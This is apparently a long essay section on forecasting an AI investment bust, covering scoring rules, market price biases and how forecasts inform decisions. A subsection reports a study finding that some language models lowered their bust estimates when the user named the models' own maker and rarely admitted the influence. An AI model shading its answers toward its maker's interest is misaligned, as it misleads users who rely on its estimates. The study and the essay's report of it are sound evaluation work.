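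If a writer thinks a question leaves out something important, it's better to add a second question than to make the first one vaguer. The second question could cover the electrical capacity of the data centres that open each year, or the number of people who build them. A vaguer question wouldn't fix either problem, because people would still disagree after the event about whether a year of cheap computing counted as a bust.

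Forecasters can also measure how much a precise question misses by estimating the probability that a panel of named judges would say in 2030 that AI investment had gone bust, first if level (b) resolves yes and then if it resolves no. If they say 85% and 10%, the spending total is a good stand-in for what people mean by a bust. If they say 50% and 40%, the writer should choose a different measure before the question opens.

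## Scoring the forecasts

Once the model question on capital spending resolves, we will know whether spending collapsed. Comparing the forecasters also requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Even with a good formula, the choice of dates can decide who scores best, and a single bust provides very little evidence about anyone's skill.

### Why honest probabilities score best

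For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both of the common rules:

- Brier score: (*p* − *o*)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln *p* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a spending collapse is *q* but states *p*. The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the second is zero only if *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 30% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 50% instead, perhaps to get more attention, raises the expected score to 0.25. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery,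 2005) points out that they encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest.

Some rules that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *o*, someone who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%. Another rule counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this rule can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side. Forecasts of 51% and 99% would earn the same credit.

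The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for events that a forecaster considers nearly impossible.

| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

If spending collapses, the Brier score gives nearly the same result for forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, although the first is ten times as high. The logarithmic score distinguishes them more clearly, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0%, so one careless answer can ruin a forecaster's whole record. A scorer could reasonably use the Brier score as the main measure and the logarithmic score as a check on very confident forecasts.

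### From several years to one

Forecasts of a bust are hard to compare because they cover different periods. One remedy is to convert them to hazard rates, where a hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet.

Forecasts over different periods can be compared by converting each to a yearly rate. If the yearly rate *h* is constant and the probability of a bust within *n* years is *P*, then (1 − *h*)^*n* = 1 − *P*, so *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). A 30% chance within three years is about 11% a year, and a 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, so the two forecasts nearly agree. Dividing 30% by three gives 10%, which is slightly too low, and the error grows with the probability. An 80% chance within three years is about 42% a year, but dividing by three gives only 27%.

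The yearly rate can vary. Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend much more in 2027, so a forecaster might put the rate for a spending collapse at 2% in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 20% in 2029. That gives a 29% chance of a collapse by the end of 2029, almost the same as a constant rate of 11%. But the chance by the end of 2028 is only 12%, against 21% for the constant rate. Two people who both say "30% within three years" may therefore give very different chances of a collapse by the end of 2028.

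This is why a forecast of when a bust will come should give a probability for each of several dates. A single most likely date would also omit the chance that no bust comes.

### The pessimist who expected the bust and lost

Suppose forecaster A gives a 40% chance of a bust by the end of year one, 65% by the end of year two and 80% by the end of year three. Forecaster B gives 10%, 20% and 30%. These forecasts imply that, if no bust has happened yet, the chance of one in the next year is 40% to 43% for A and 10% to 13% for B. The table shows each forecaster's mean Brier score over the three dates.

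| When the bust comes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 0.174 | 0.647 |
| Year two | 0.1075 | 0.38 |
| Year three | 0.2075 | 0.18 |
| Not within three years | 0.4075 | 0.047 |

If the bust comes in year three, the answers for the three dates are no, no and yes. A's score is (0.40² + 0.65² + 0.20²) / 3 = 0.2075, and B's is (0.10² + 0.20² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.18. B gets the better score, although A expected a bust and B thought it probably wouldn't happen.

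B's supporters can say that this is right, because A thought a bust within two years was nearly twice as likely as not, and none happened. Excusing A would mean accepting the old defence that a forecaster was wrong only about the timing.

A's supporters can still reasonably reply that A gave a 15% chance of the bust coming in year three itself, while B gave only 10%. On the question "In which year, if any, will the bust come?", A would have won, with a logarithmic score of 1.90 against 2.30. The questions by date count A's premature expectations twice, at the end of year one and again at the end of year two.

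Statisticians have had the same argument about football forecasts. Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton proposed that when the home team wins, a forecast should get more credit for probability it gave to a draw than to an away win, because a draw is closer to what happened. The rule they favoured, the ranked probability score, adds up squared errors in cumulative probabilities, as the A and B table does before averaging. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputed the value of this extra credit. In simulated comparisons, the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result, identified the perfect forecasts faster than the ranked probability score did.

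How close a forecast comes probably matters more for a bust than for a football match. A lender who prepared for a collapse in December 2028 will still benefit if it comes in January 2029. This favours scoring forecasts of whether the bust will happen by a given date, but the score for the exact year is easy to publish as well. If the two scores produce different winners, readers have reason not to put much weight on who won.

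Wheatcroft also argued that a single outcome can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. If the true yearly rate is constant here, A has the better expected score above about 24% and B below it. A bust in year three could easily happen at a rate of 15% or 35%.

### How the choice of dates decides the winner

The result for year three also depends on which dates are scored, so anyone who chooses them after the bust can choose the winner. Without the question about year one, A would win by 0.231 to 0.265. A would also win if the questions continued for two more years and A gave 88% and 92% for the end of years four and five, while B gave 40% and 50%. The bust in year three would make both answers yes, and the five-date averages would be 0.129 for A and 0.23 for B.

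The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, removes some of this freedom by scoring the forecast at every moment instead of on a few dates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the Brier score added up over all possible thresholds. Let *G*(*t*) be the stated probability that the bust has happened by time *t*. The CRPS adds up a penalty of *G*(*t*)² at each moment before the bust and (1 − *G*(*t*))² at each moment from then until the end of the period.

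We can apply the CRPS to A and B by assuming that their probabilities rise in a straight line between year-ends and dividing the total by three years. If the bust comes on the first day of year three, A scores 0.137 and B scores 0.197, so A wins because lower scores are better. If it comes on the last day, B wins with 0.03 against A's 0.287. The two scores are equal if the bust comes around the middle of March. Under the cruder method, which uses only year-end dates, B wins by the same margin whenever the bust comes in year three, because that method ignores differences in timing within the year.

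Someone still has to decide when the scoring period ends, and a longer period would again help A. For the model question on capital spending, daily scoring would be pointless because companies publish quarterly, so the natural alternative is to average the scores over the 12 quarter-ends from March 2027 to December 2029.

### When the forecaster gets the score

A forecast of a bust can come true before the deadline, unlike a forecast of no bust. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) showed in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that this gives forecasters who prefer early rewards a reason to exaggerate an event's probability. If they receive their score as soon as the event happens, they give extra weight to the outcomes in which it happens early.

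In the simplest version, a forecaster believes the event has probability *q*, including a probability *e* that it happens early, and values an early reward a fraction *r* more than a late one. With this preference, the report with the best expected Brier score is (*q* + *er*) / (1 + *er*). If *q* = 30%, *e* = 20% and *r* = 10%, the forecaster does best by reporting 31.4% instead of 30%. The CRPS has the same weakness if forecasters receive their scores when the event happens.

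They looked for this effect in forecasts by 202 active Metaculus users on 2,005 yes-or-no questions. Some questions had an answer on a scheduled date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election. Others could resolve yes at any time before a deadline. When users gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if it had a scheduled date, but only 17.1% of the time if it could happen at any time before a deadline. The difference remained when they compared forecasts by the same user and adjusted for topic.

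Impatience may not be the whole explanation. Hoga and Lehmann's fitted model implies that users typically gave a 36.4% chance to an event that could happen early when they would have given 32.9% to an equally likely event on a fixed date. For impatience alone to produce that gap, users would have to value an early point at least 17% more than a late one, though the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. People may instead overestimate the chance of sudden change. Hoga and Lehmann consider this less likely, because forecasts were too low on questions about whether something would not happen. But someone who overestimates sudden change would also give forecasts that are too low on those questions.

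Forecasts of an AI bust before a deadline are probably somewhat too high. To correct this, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask about several fixed dates and withhold all scores for a date until it arrives. If spending collapses in early 2028, pessimists would still wait until the end of 2029 to be scored on the 2029 question, as optimists would have had to if there had been no collapse.

### How little one bust can prove

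Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a bust every year, another gives 25%, and the true rate is 10%. Their Brier scores are as follows.

| | 10% forecaster | 25% forecaster | Advantage of the 10% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year without a bust | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 |
| Year with a bust | 0.81 | 0.5625 | −0.2475 |

The average yearly advantage is 0.9 × 0.0525 − 0.1 × 0.2475 = 0.0225. The two possible yearly values are 0.30 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.30 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09, four times the average. Over *n* independent years, the standard error of the average is 0.09/√*n*.

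The average advantage is significant at the usual one-sided 5% level if it is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. This is a simple form of the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to compare forecasters. Setting 0.0225 × √*n* / 0.09 = 1.645 gives √*n* = 6.58, so *n* is about 43 years. The logarithmic score gives 56 years.

Even 43 years is optimistic. With average luck, the result would only just reach the threshold by then, so the test would still miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 99 years.

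In the short run, the worse forecaster often looks better. If a bust comes in the first year, a reader who began with no preference should be about 71% confident in the 25% forecaster, because that forecaster thought a bust 2.5 times as likely as the 10% forecaster did. It would take about five quiet years to cancel this out. The chance of at least one bust in five years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and if one comes, the 25% forecaster will be ahead at the end of that period, even though 10% is the true rate.

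Forecasts of American presidential elections have the same problem. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who guesses at random. Investment busts are harder to score because they don't follow a calendar and people can dispute what counts as one.

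### More questions, and why they help less than expected

Asking more questions by splitting the same one into shorter periods adds very little, because busts are rare and asking every month doesn't produce more of them. If the two forecasters answered monthly at the same underlying rates, the calculation above would require about 420 months, or 35 years instead of 43.

Different questions help more, such as those in the question cluster about chip rents, Oracle's borrowing costs and Anthropic's revenue, but their answers tend to move together. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over *T* elections with *N* states each, when the errors in any two states have correlation *ρ*: σ²(1 − *ρ*)/(*NT*) + σ²*ρ*/*T*. Adding states shrinks only the first term.

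If the outcomes of *N* AI questions in one year have a correlation of *ρ*, the questions are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions are equivalent to about four independent ones, and no number of questions is equivalent to more than five. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two a year, so collecting 43 independent outcomes would take at least 22 years. With a correlation of 0.2, it would take at least nine.

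The forecaster who best predicts next quarter's chip rental prices may have no special insight into whether spending will collapse in 2029. Short-term questions are a good way to identify forecasters who are careless or badly overconfident, but they are weaker evidence of who understands busts, unless they concern the steps by which a bust would happen.

### Fair comparisons

A Brier score means little on its own, because anyone can score close to zero by giving 1% to events that almost never happen. Forecasters therefore often compare their score with that of a simple reference forecast. *CERES* (2026), which describes a system for predicting food crises, uses the Brier skill score, 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score), with past frequencies as the reference. A positive result means the forecaster did better than the reference.

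Skill scores work badly for rare events. Suppose the reference forecast for A and B is 5%, 10% and 15% by the three dates. If the bust comes in year three, the reference scores 0.245, and the skill scores are 0.15 for A and 0.27 for B. If no bust comes, the reference scores 0.012, and the skill scores are −34 for A and −3 for B. These last two are so far below zero because the skill score divides by the reference score, which is tiny when no bust comes. Reporting the difference from the reference score instead avoids this problem. Forecasters can still disagree about which past booms to count when setting the reference, so a scorer has to publish the reference forecast in advance, like any other forecast.

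Everyone should also answer the same questions on the same dates. A person who first forecasts in 2029, after two quarters of falling orders, knows far more than someone who forecast in 2026. And if people can skip questions, they will skip the hard ones. A scorer can freeze all forecasts at the end of each quarter and replace missing answers with the reference forecast, so that skipping a question scores no better than the base rate. The main limit is that most people who publicly call AI a bubble will never take part. A scorer can only assign their statements a range of probabilities, which will often be too wide to rank the people who made them.

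Years without a crash must count as much as years with one. Lerch and colleagues showed why with a simulation in which one forecaster used the available information perfectly and an "extremist" always predicted values far too high. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's average CRPS was 0.46 and the extremist's was 2.05 (lower is better). On only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if they know that people will check their work only after a disaster.

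Someone who cares mainly about severe busts can still give them more weight without this distortion, by asking for probabilities of falls of every size and giving more weight in the CRPS to thresholds beyond, say, a 25% fall in spending. Because these weights apply to the questions and don't depend on the outcome, forecasters still expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe.

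### What market odds leave out

Several factors can make a contract's price differ from the probability traders assign to the event. For example, a contract that pays $1 if AI spending collapses might trade at 20 cents even if traders don't believe the chance of a collapse is 20%.

One reason a prediction market price can differ from traders' beliefs is the interest they give up while their money is locked up. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a contract paying $1 if he did not return cost about 96 cents. Few traders can have believed the 4% chance of a return that this price implied. The buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of a year. Nearly certain contracts tended to be priced lower the further they were from settlement, and this effect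 shrank by 48% to 88% when Gebele and Matthes adjusted prices for the delay.

The distortion can be large for a question that takes three years to resolve. Suppose traders want 4% a year on their money and agree that the chance of a spending collapse is 10%. A "yes" contract is then worth about 9 cents today, and a "no" contract about 80 cents. A pair always pays $1, so a trader can create one for $1 and sell the "yes" half, but this is worthwhile only if "yes" sells for more than 20 cents. The "yes" price can therefore be anywhere between 9 and 20 cents without offering anyone a profit. Interest on deposits narrows this range. Kalshi pays it, and Polymarket has introduced 4% a year on some long-running questions.

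Fees and thin trading widen the range again. If a trade costs 1 cent in fees and the bid-ask spread, someone who thinks a 6-cent contract is worth 6.8 cents has no reason to buy it and push the price up. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) lists further problems, including traders large enough to move a price, money split between similar contracts, and prices that don't change after relevant news.

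Even in a busy market, the price can differ from the traders' average belief. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a result to this effect by the economist Charles Manski. In a simple case, all traders stake the same sum on whichever side looks profitable. For the bets to balance at 20 cents, one fifth of the traders must think the chance is above 20%. But their estimates could be just above 20% or far above it, and the other traders' estimates could be just below or far below, so the average belief could be anything from 4% to 36%.

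Market prices can also overstate the chance of a crash because investors value a payout more when they have lost money. An investor with a lot of AI shares may pay more than the expected payout for a contract that pays when those shares collapse, as homeowners do for fire insurance. The prices of share options include this premium too, so the crash probabilities people derive from them are too high, especially in a panic, as *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) explains. In the paper's standard case, the value of an extra dollar to an investor is inversely proportional to the square of their wealth. If a crash cuts wealth by 30%, a dollar is worth about twice as much (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04), and a contract that pays $1 in a crash with a true chance of 10% is priced at about 18 cents. The effect is probably much smaller in Polymarket's question about an AI bubble, which had too little money in it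 to insure anyone's portfolio.

For an unlikely event such as a bust, interest and insurance both tend to push the price above the true chance. Bettors' fondness for long shots can do the same. This last bias is difficult to correct for because it varies by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices in political markets are often too close to 50%, so that long shots cost too much, while prices for near-term weather are if anything too extreme. Too few questions about AI busts have resolved for anyone to estimate the right correction.

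### Language models and the company in the question

Language models also give probabilities of an AI bust when asked. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, July 2026) reported that some models' answers depend on which company the user mentions.

Six models estimated the chance that the AI bubble would pop within five years. In most versions of the question, the user mentioned considering an investment in Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI. The company named shouldn't affect the estimate, since the question is about the whole industry. Each model gave 1,000 answers to each version, in three different wordings. The table compares each model's average estimate when the user named its own maker with its average for the other five companies.

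| Model | Maker | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | about 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | +1.2 |

The Claude models thus made a bust look less likely to someone considering Anthropic. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimates. The size of the effect also depended on the wording. For Opus 4.8 it ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 points, and for Opus 4.6 it disappeared with one of the three wordings.

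Betley and colleagues consider a more innocent explanation, that a model may treat the question as partly about whether the named company is a good investment. Some of the models' reasoning did discuss the company's own prospects. But that can't easily explain the result of a second test, which asked whether any company would reach human-level AI using language models. Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3 points higher when a sceptical post quoted in the question tagged Anthropic. The comparison between makers is less reliable, because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models.

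A shift of 6.5 points is modest. If the unbiased answer were a 50% chance of a bust within five years, the shift would lower the implied yearly probability from about 13% to 11% and worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.004 (0.065²). But asking the same model many times doesn't average out the error, and a user who sees one answer can't detect it. Anyone forecasting with these models should leave company names and investment plans out of the question, try several wordings and compare models from different makers.

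## Using the forecasts to make decisions

A forecast of an AI bust is useful only if some probability of a bust would change what someone does. A charity that would hire the same staff whether the chance was 5% or 50% has no use for the number, however accurate. Different organisations also need forecasts of different events, and many care most about what would follow a bust.

### The cost-loss rule

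Weather forecasters have long had a rule for this kind of decision. If a precaution costs *C* whether or not the bad event happens, and avoids a loss of *L* if it does, the precaution saves money on average when the probability of the event is greater than *C*/*L*. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits the rule to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

Suppose a charity can hold a cash reserve for a year. Holding it costs 2 units, because the money can't fund research in the meantime. In a bust, the reserve would save 15 units, because the charity wouldn't have to sack researchers and later replace them. Holding the reserve is therefore worthwhile on average if the probability of a bust that year is above 2/15, or about 13%.

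| Chance of a bust that year | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 10% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 3 | +1 |
| 40% | 6 | +4 |

This charity doesn't need to know whether the chance is 20% or 40%, since it should hold the reserve either way. It should pay for better forecasts only if they might move its estimate across 13%. Suppose its current estimate is 10%, and further research has a one-in-four chance of raising it to 28% and would otherwise lower it to 4%. Without the research, the charity holds no reserve and expects to lose 1.5. With the research, it holds the reserve only if the estimate rises to 28%, and its expected cost is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.95. The research is therefore worth up to 0.55. It would be worth nothing to a charity with a threshold of 50%, which would hold no reserve at either estimate.

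The probability has to cover the same period as the cost. A 30% chance of a bust within three years averages only about 11% a year, which is below 13%, so a reserve that costs 2 every year isn't worth holding. If the yearly chance is 2% in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 20% in 2029, the charity should hold the reserve only in 2029.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) adds that the simple rule works only if the forecasts are reliable, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Hoga and Lehmann found on Metaculus that forecasts of events that could happen at any time before a deadline tend to be too high. Someone who uses these forecasts without adjusting them will therefore act too often.

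The rule also treats a loss of 15 as fifteen times as bad as a loss of 1. If a bust would force the charity to close, *L* should include the value of everything the charity would have done afterwards. Raising *L* to 40 lowers the threshold to 5%.

### Which event matters to whom

The table lists, for each of five users, the event that matters to them, a question they could watch and how much advance notice they need. All but the charity can use the model question on capital spending or one of the faster signals in the question cluster.

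| User | Event | Question | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research charity funded by AI shares | share-price crash | Will its donors' main holdings stay at least 50% below their peak for three months? | about a year, to build a reserve |
| Government planning AI laws | spending collapse | Will the four companies' annual capex fall by 25%? | one to two years, to draft and pass a law |
| Government planning power supply | spending collapse | The same, with a deadline in 2031 | several years, to build plants and power lines |
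| AI developer that needs outside capital | funding squeeze | Will Oracle's bonds yield two points more than similar bonds? | one to two years, between ordering computing and using it |
| Forecaster of AI progress | slower growth in computing power | Will Nvidia's data-centre revenue fall by 20%? | little, because progress would slow some time after orders |

The charity needs a question about share prices because a crash could reduce its donors' wealth. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, pointed out that many people who fund AI safety research hold AI shares. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, apparently still had investments in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall in the same crash, so donors' capital might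 halve even if data-centre spending stayed at a record high.

Todd used option prices to estimate a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would fall by more than half within a year. That is barely above the 13% threshold, and option prices tend to overstate the risk of a crash. But the shares lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022, and nearly half in autumn 2026. A charity whose donors held mostly Nvidia shares should probably keep the reserve.

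Donors could instead sell their AI shares. One reader of Todd's post urged them to, because people who profit from AI companies have a conflict of interest when they fund efforts to restrain those companies. Todd shared the worry but replied that if AI transformed the economy, investors with no AI shares could miss over 95% of the possible gains. Some donors hold the shares as a "mission hedge", so that they have more money if AI advances quickly and safety work becomes more urgent. Another reader suggested that if money can achieve most after a crash, when there is more time left, donors should instead hold assets that rise when AI shares fall. A charity doesn't have to settle this argument, because it can ask donors to pledge a fixed sum in dollars a year ahead.

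Inexpensive preparations for a bust can be worthwhile at a much lower probability than expensive ones. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) urges the US Congress to debate its response before a crash, because legislators in a hurry shelve any reform that takes time to design. He wants Congress to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, pay for research that companies stop funding, expand unemployment insurance and refuse to bail out AI companies. Drafting such laws costs little. If having a law ready in time would save 50 times the cost of drafting it, a 2% chance of a bust is enough to justify the work, even for a legislator who thinks Ramzanali is far too pessimistic.

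An AI investment bust could mainly hurt the technology industry, as in 2000, or spread through the whole economy, as in 2008. Which one happens would largely depend on the scale of AI investment and how companies finance it, including their use of opaque debt. A government worried about an economy-wide bust should therefore watch credit spreads as well as capital spending.

Planners have to commit to a power plant years before it can supply electricity, and it then runs for decades. A two-year pause in data-centre construction may therefore not matter to them, but a lasting collapse would leave other customers paying for unused capacity. Regulators can shift some of that risk onto the data centres. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centres served by one utility, AEP Ohio, to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Such a rule reduces the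 loss other customers would face in a bust, so a planner can accept a higher probability of one and still build.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI developers often have to buy computing power before they know how much their customers will want. If they buy too much, their profit margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers leave. Suppose a block of capacity costs 10 and would bring in 14 if demand holds up, but nothing in a bust. If *p* is the probability of a bust, buying the block makes sense when 14 × (1 − *p*) is more than 10, which means *p* is below about 29%.

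Sources disagree about how much an AI developer has to fear from a funding squeeze. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's computing plans. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps design the chips, covers most of the possible losses on $30 billion. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, but The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out computing power.

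Epoch AI's evidence is more detailed, but it comes from loans agreed before share prices fell in the autumn, so it can't show how lenders would behave in a panic. Anthropic is also an unusually strong borrower. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, and it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A credit squeeze would probably slow its expansion without threatening its existing business, but a smaller developer with little revenue might not survive.

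### If spending falls by a quarter

Most of these users need to know how a bust would affect them, not just how likely one is. For example, two charities might both put the probability of a share-price crash at 40%. One thinks its donors would cut their gifts in 30% of crashes, so the chance that it will need its reserve is 12%, just below the threshold for holding it. The other thinks its donors would do so in 80% of crashes, so its chance is 32%, which is high enough to justify holding the reserve.

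Forecasters can quantify such links with conditional questions. Three are especially useful: if capex fell by 25%, would frontier computing power still grow, would safety budgets shrink, and would regulation become easier?

Computing power would almost certainly keep growing during a bust. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If spending on chips fell by 25% in a year, companies would still buy 0.75 × 1.49 ≈ 1.12 times as much computing power as in the year before. Total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so about 62% of the capacity at the end of that year was new. If companies added 1.12 times that amount the next year and no chips wore out, the total would grow 1.69-fold.

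The effect on AI abilities is less certain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*:

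- *Y* = *F*(*AC*)
- d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

For *A* to grow at a steady rate, *A*^*β* must grow as fast as *E*^*λ*, so *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*. If *F* is a power law with exponent *γ*, and *C* and *E* both grow at rate *g*, then *Y* grows at rate *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*. Since *γ*, *λ* and *β* are constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

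Applying this rule to the growth in total capacity gives rough estimates for a bust.

| | Computing bought, compared with the year before | Growth in total capacity | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2.5× | 2.6× | 7 months |
| Spending falls 25% | 1.12× | 1.69× | about 13 months |
| Spending falls 50% | 0.75× | 1.46× | about 18 months |

If spending fell by a quarter and progress stayed at the slower rate, a milestone four doublings away would arrive after 52 months instead of 28. Whitfill and colleagues found even longer delays when they used OpenAI's own 2025 forecasts of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI first completes month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies.

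The weakest assumption is that only computing power limits research. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. If that work can replace experiments, a spending collapse would slow AI progress less than estimated in the table. The data behind the model are also limited. A single slope fitted two families of language models fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation within them, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

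Frontier developers might also do better than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI notes that they use a minority of the world's AI computing, so they can grow by taking a larger share. One reader thought a burst would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Todd replied that past investment had already "baked in" a lot of growth, so a cut in investment might take a couple of years to have an effect. But he added that companies now pay for more of their computing with debt, so a crash in share prices is more likely to hurt investment.

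Safety budgets are harder to forecast, partly because the main developers don't publish theirs. Ramzanali expects companies in a bust to pause spending on research and development, and safety teams may be among the first to lose funding because they bring in little revenue. Outside charities depend instead on the value of their donors' shares. If cheaper models caused the fall in spending, Meta's shares might rise, and donors who hold them could give more. A checkable question is whether three named funders will give at least 25% less to AI safety in the year after a share-price crash than in the year before. Todd expected a noticeable fall in funding, but smaller than the one in 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed a large donor.

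Conditional forecasts are hard to score. If the chance of a spending collapse is 10%, a forecast of what would follow a collapse has a 90% chance of never resolving. Conditional forecasts also don't reveal causes. AI progress might be slower after a bust because the bust left developers with fewer chips, or because progress was already slowing and investors pulled out when they noticed. Asking separately about a bust in which AI revenue is still growing would help distinguish these explanations.

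### Would a crash make AI easier to restrict?

Some campaigners hope for a crash. Remmelt, the activist who lost the $25,000 bet, titled an October 2024 post *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) argued that executives short of money would struggle to resist coordinated campaigns, while journalists turned on the companies and the public grew angry about the waste. He wanted funding for a movement outside the AI safety community that would be ready to act when a crash came. You can accept this argument without thinking a crash is likely, because preparing costs little. But it depends on a crash bringing a large benefit, which his critics doubt.

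In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects that AI progress would continue after a bubble burst, but that AI safety policy would suffer. He argues that dangerous systems would still arrive because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. The people who warn about these systems earned their credibility by being right that AI would advance faster than expected, and he expects politicians who believed a bubble had burst to stop listening to them. Todd similarly feared that those who had urged caution would look like alarmists for a while.

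On this point they mostly agree with Remmelt, who also expects people who talk about powerful AI after a crash to be ridiculed. They disagree about which laws are worth having. Remmelt wants broad limits on AI companies that artists, workers and environmentalists might all campaign for. Leicht is mainly concerned with rules for the most capable models, and regards a populist backlash as a danger. A crash could make Remmelt's laws easier to pass and Leicht's harder, so a forecasting question about whether regulation becomes easier to pass should name the law.

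History partly supports Remmelt. In July 2002, a month after WorldCom admitted its false accounts, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which imposed much stricter rules on company accounts and auditors. The House of Representatives had already passed its own version in April, which also supports Ramzanali's advice to prepare early. But the act dealt with fraud and did not restrict the internet or telecoms networks. An AI crash might likewise lead to tighter rules on data-centre lending but no new rules on the models.

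Remmelt's description of AI companies as weak is also out of date. In early 2025 he stressed that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year and could lose users to cheaper models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year to over $40 billion. Companies of that size could still afford lobbyists after a crash. They could also rent chips cheaply, because installed data centres keep working when their owners go bankrupt.

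Governments might step in too. A reader of Remmelt's 2025 post thought the United States would prop up its AI companies because of competition with China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that the companies might turn to military contracts to survive, and that China's AI industry is better insulated from a financial shock. A government that relied on AI companies for weapons would probably be reluctant to restrict them. Remmelt disagreed with the reader but, unlike most people in this debate, said in advance what would change his mind: more military contracts, or public support on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act.

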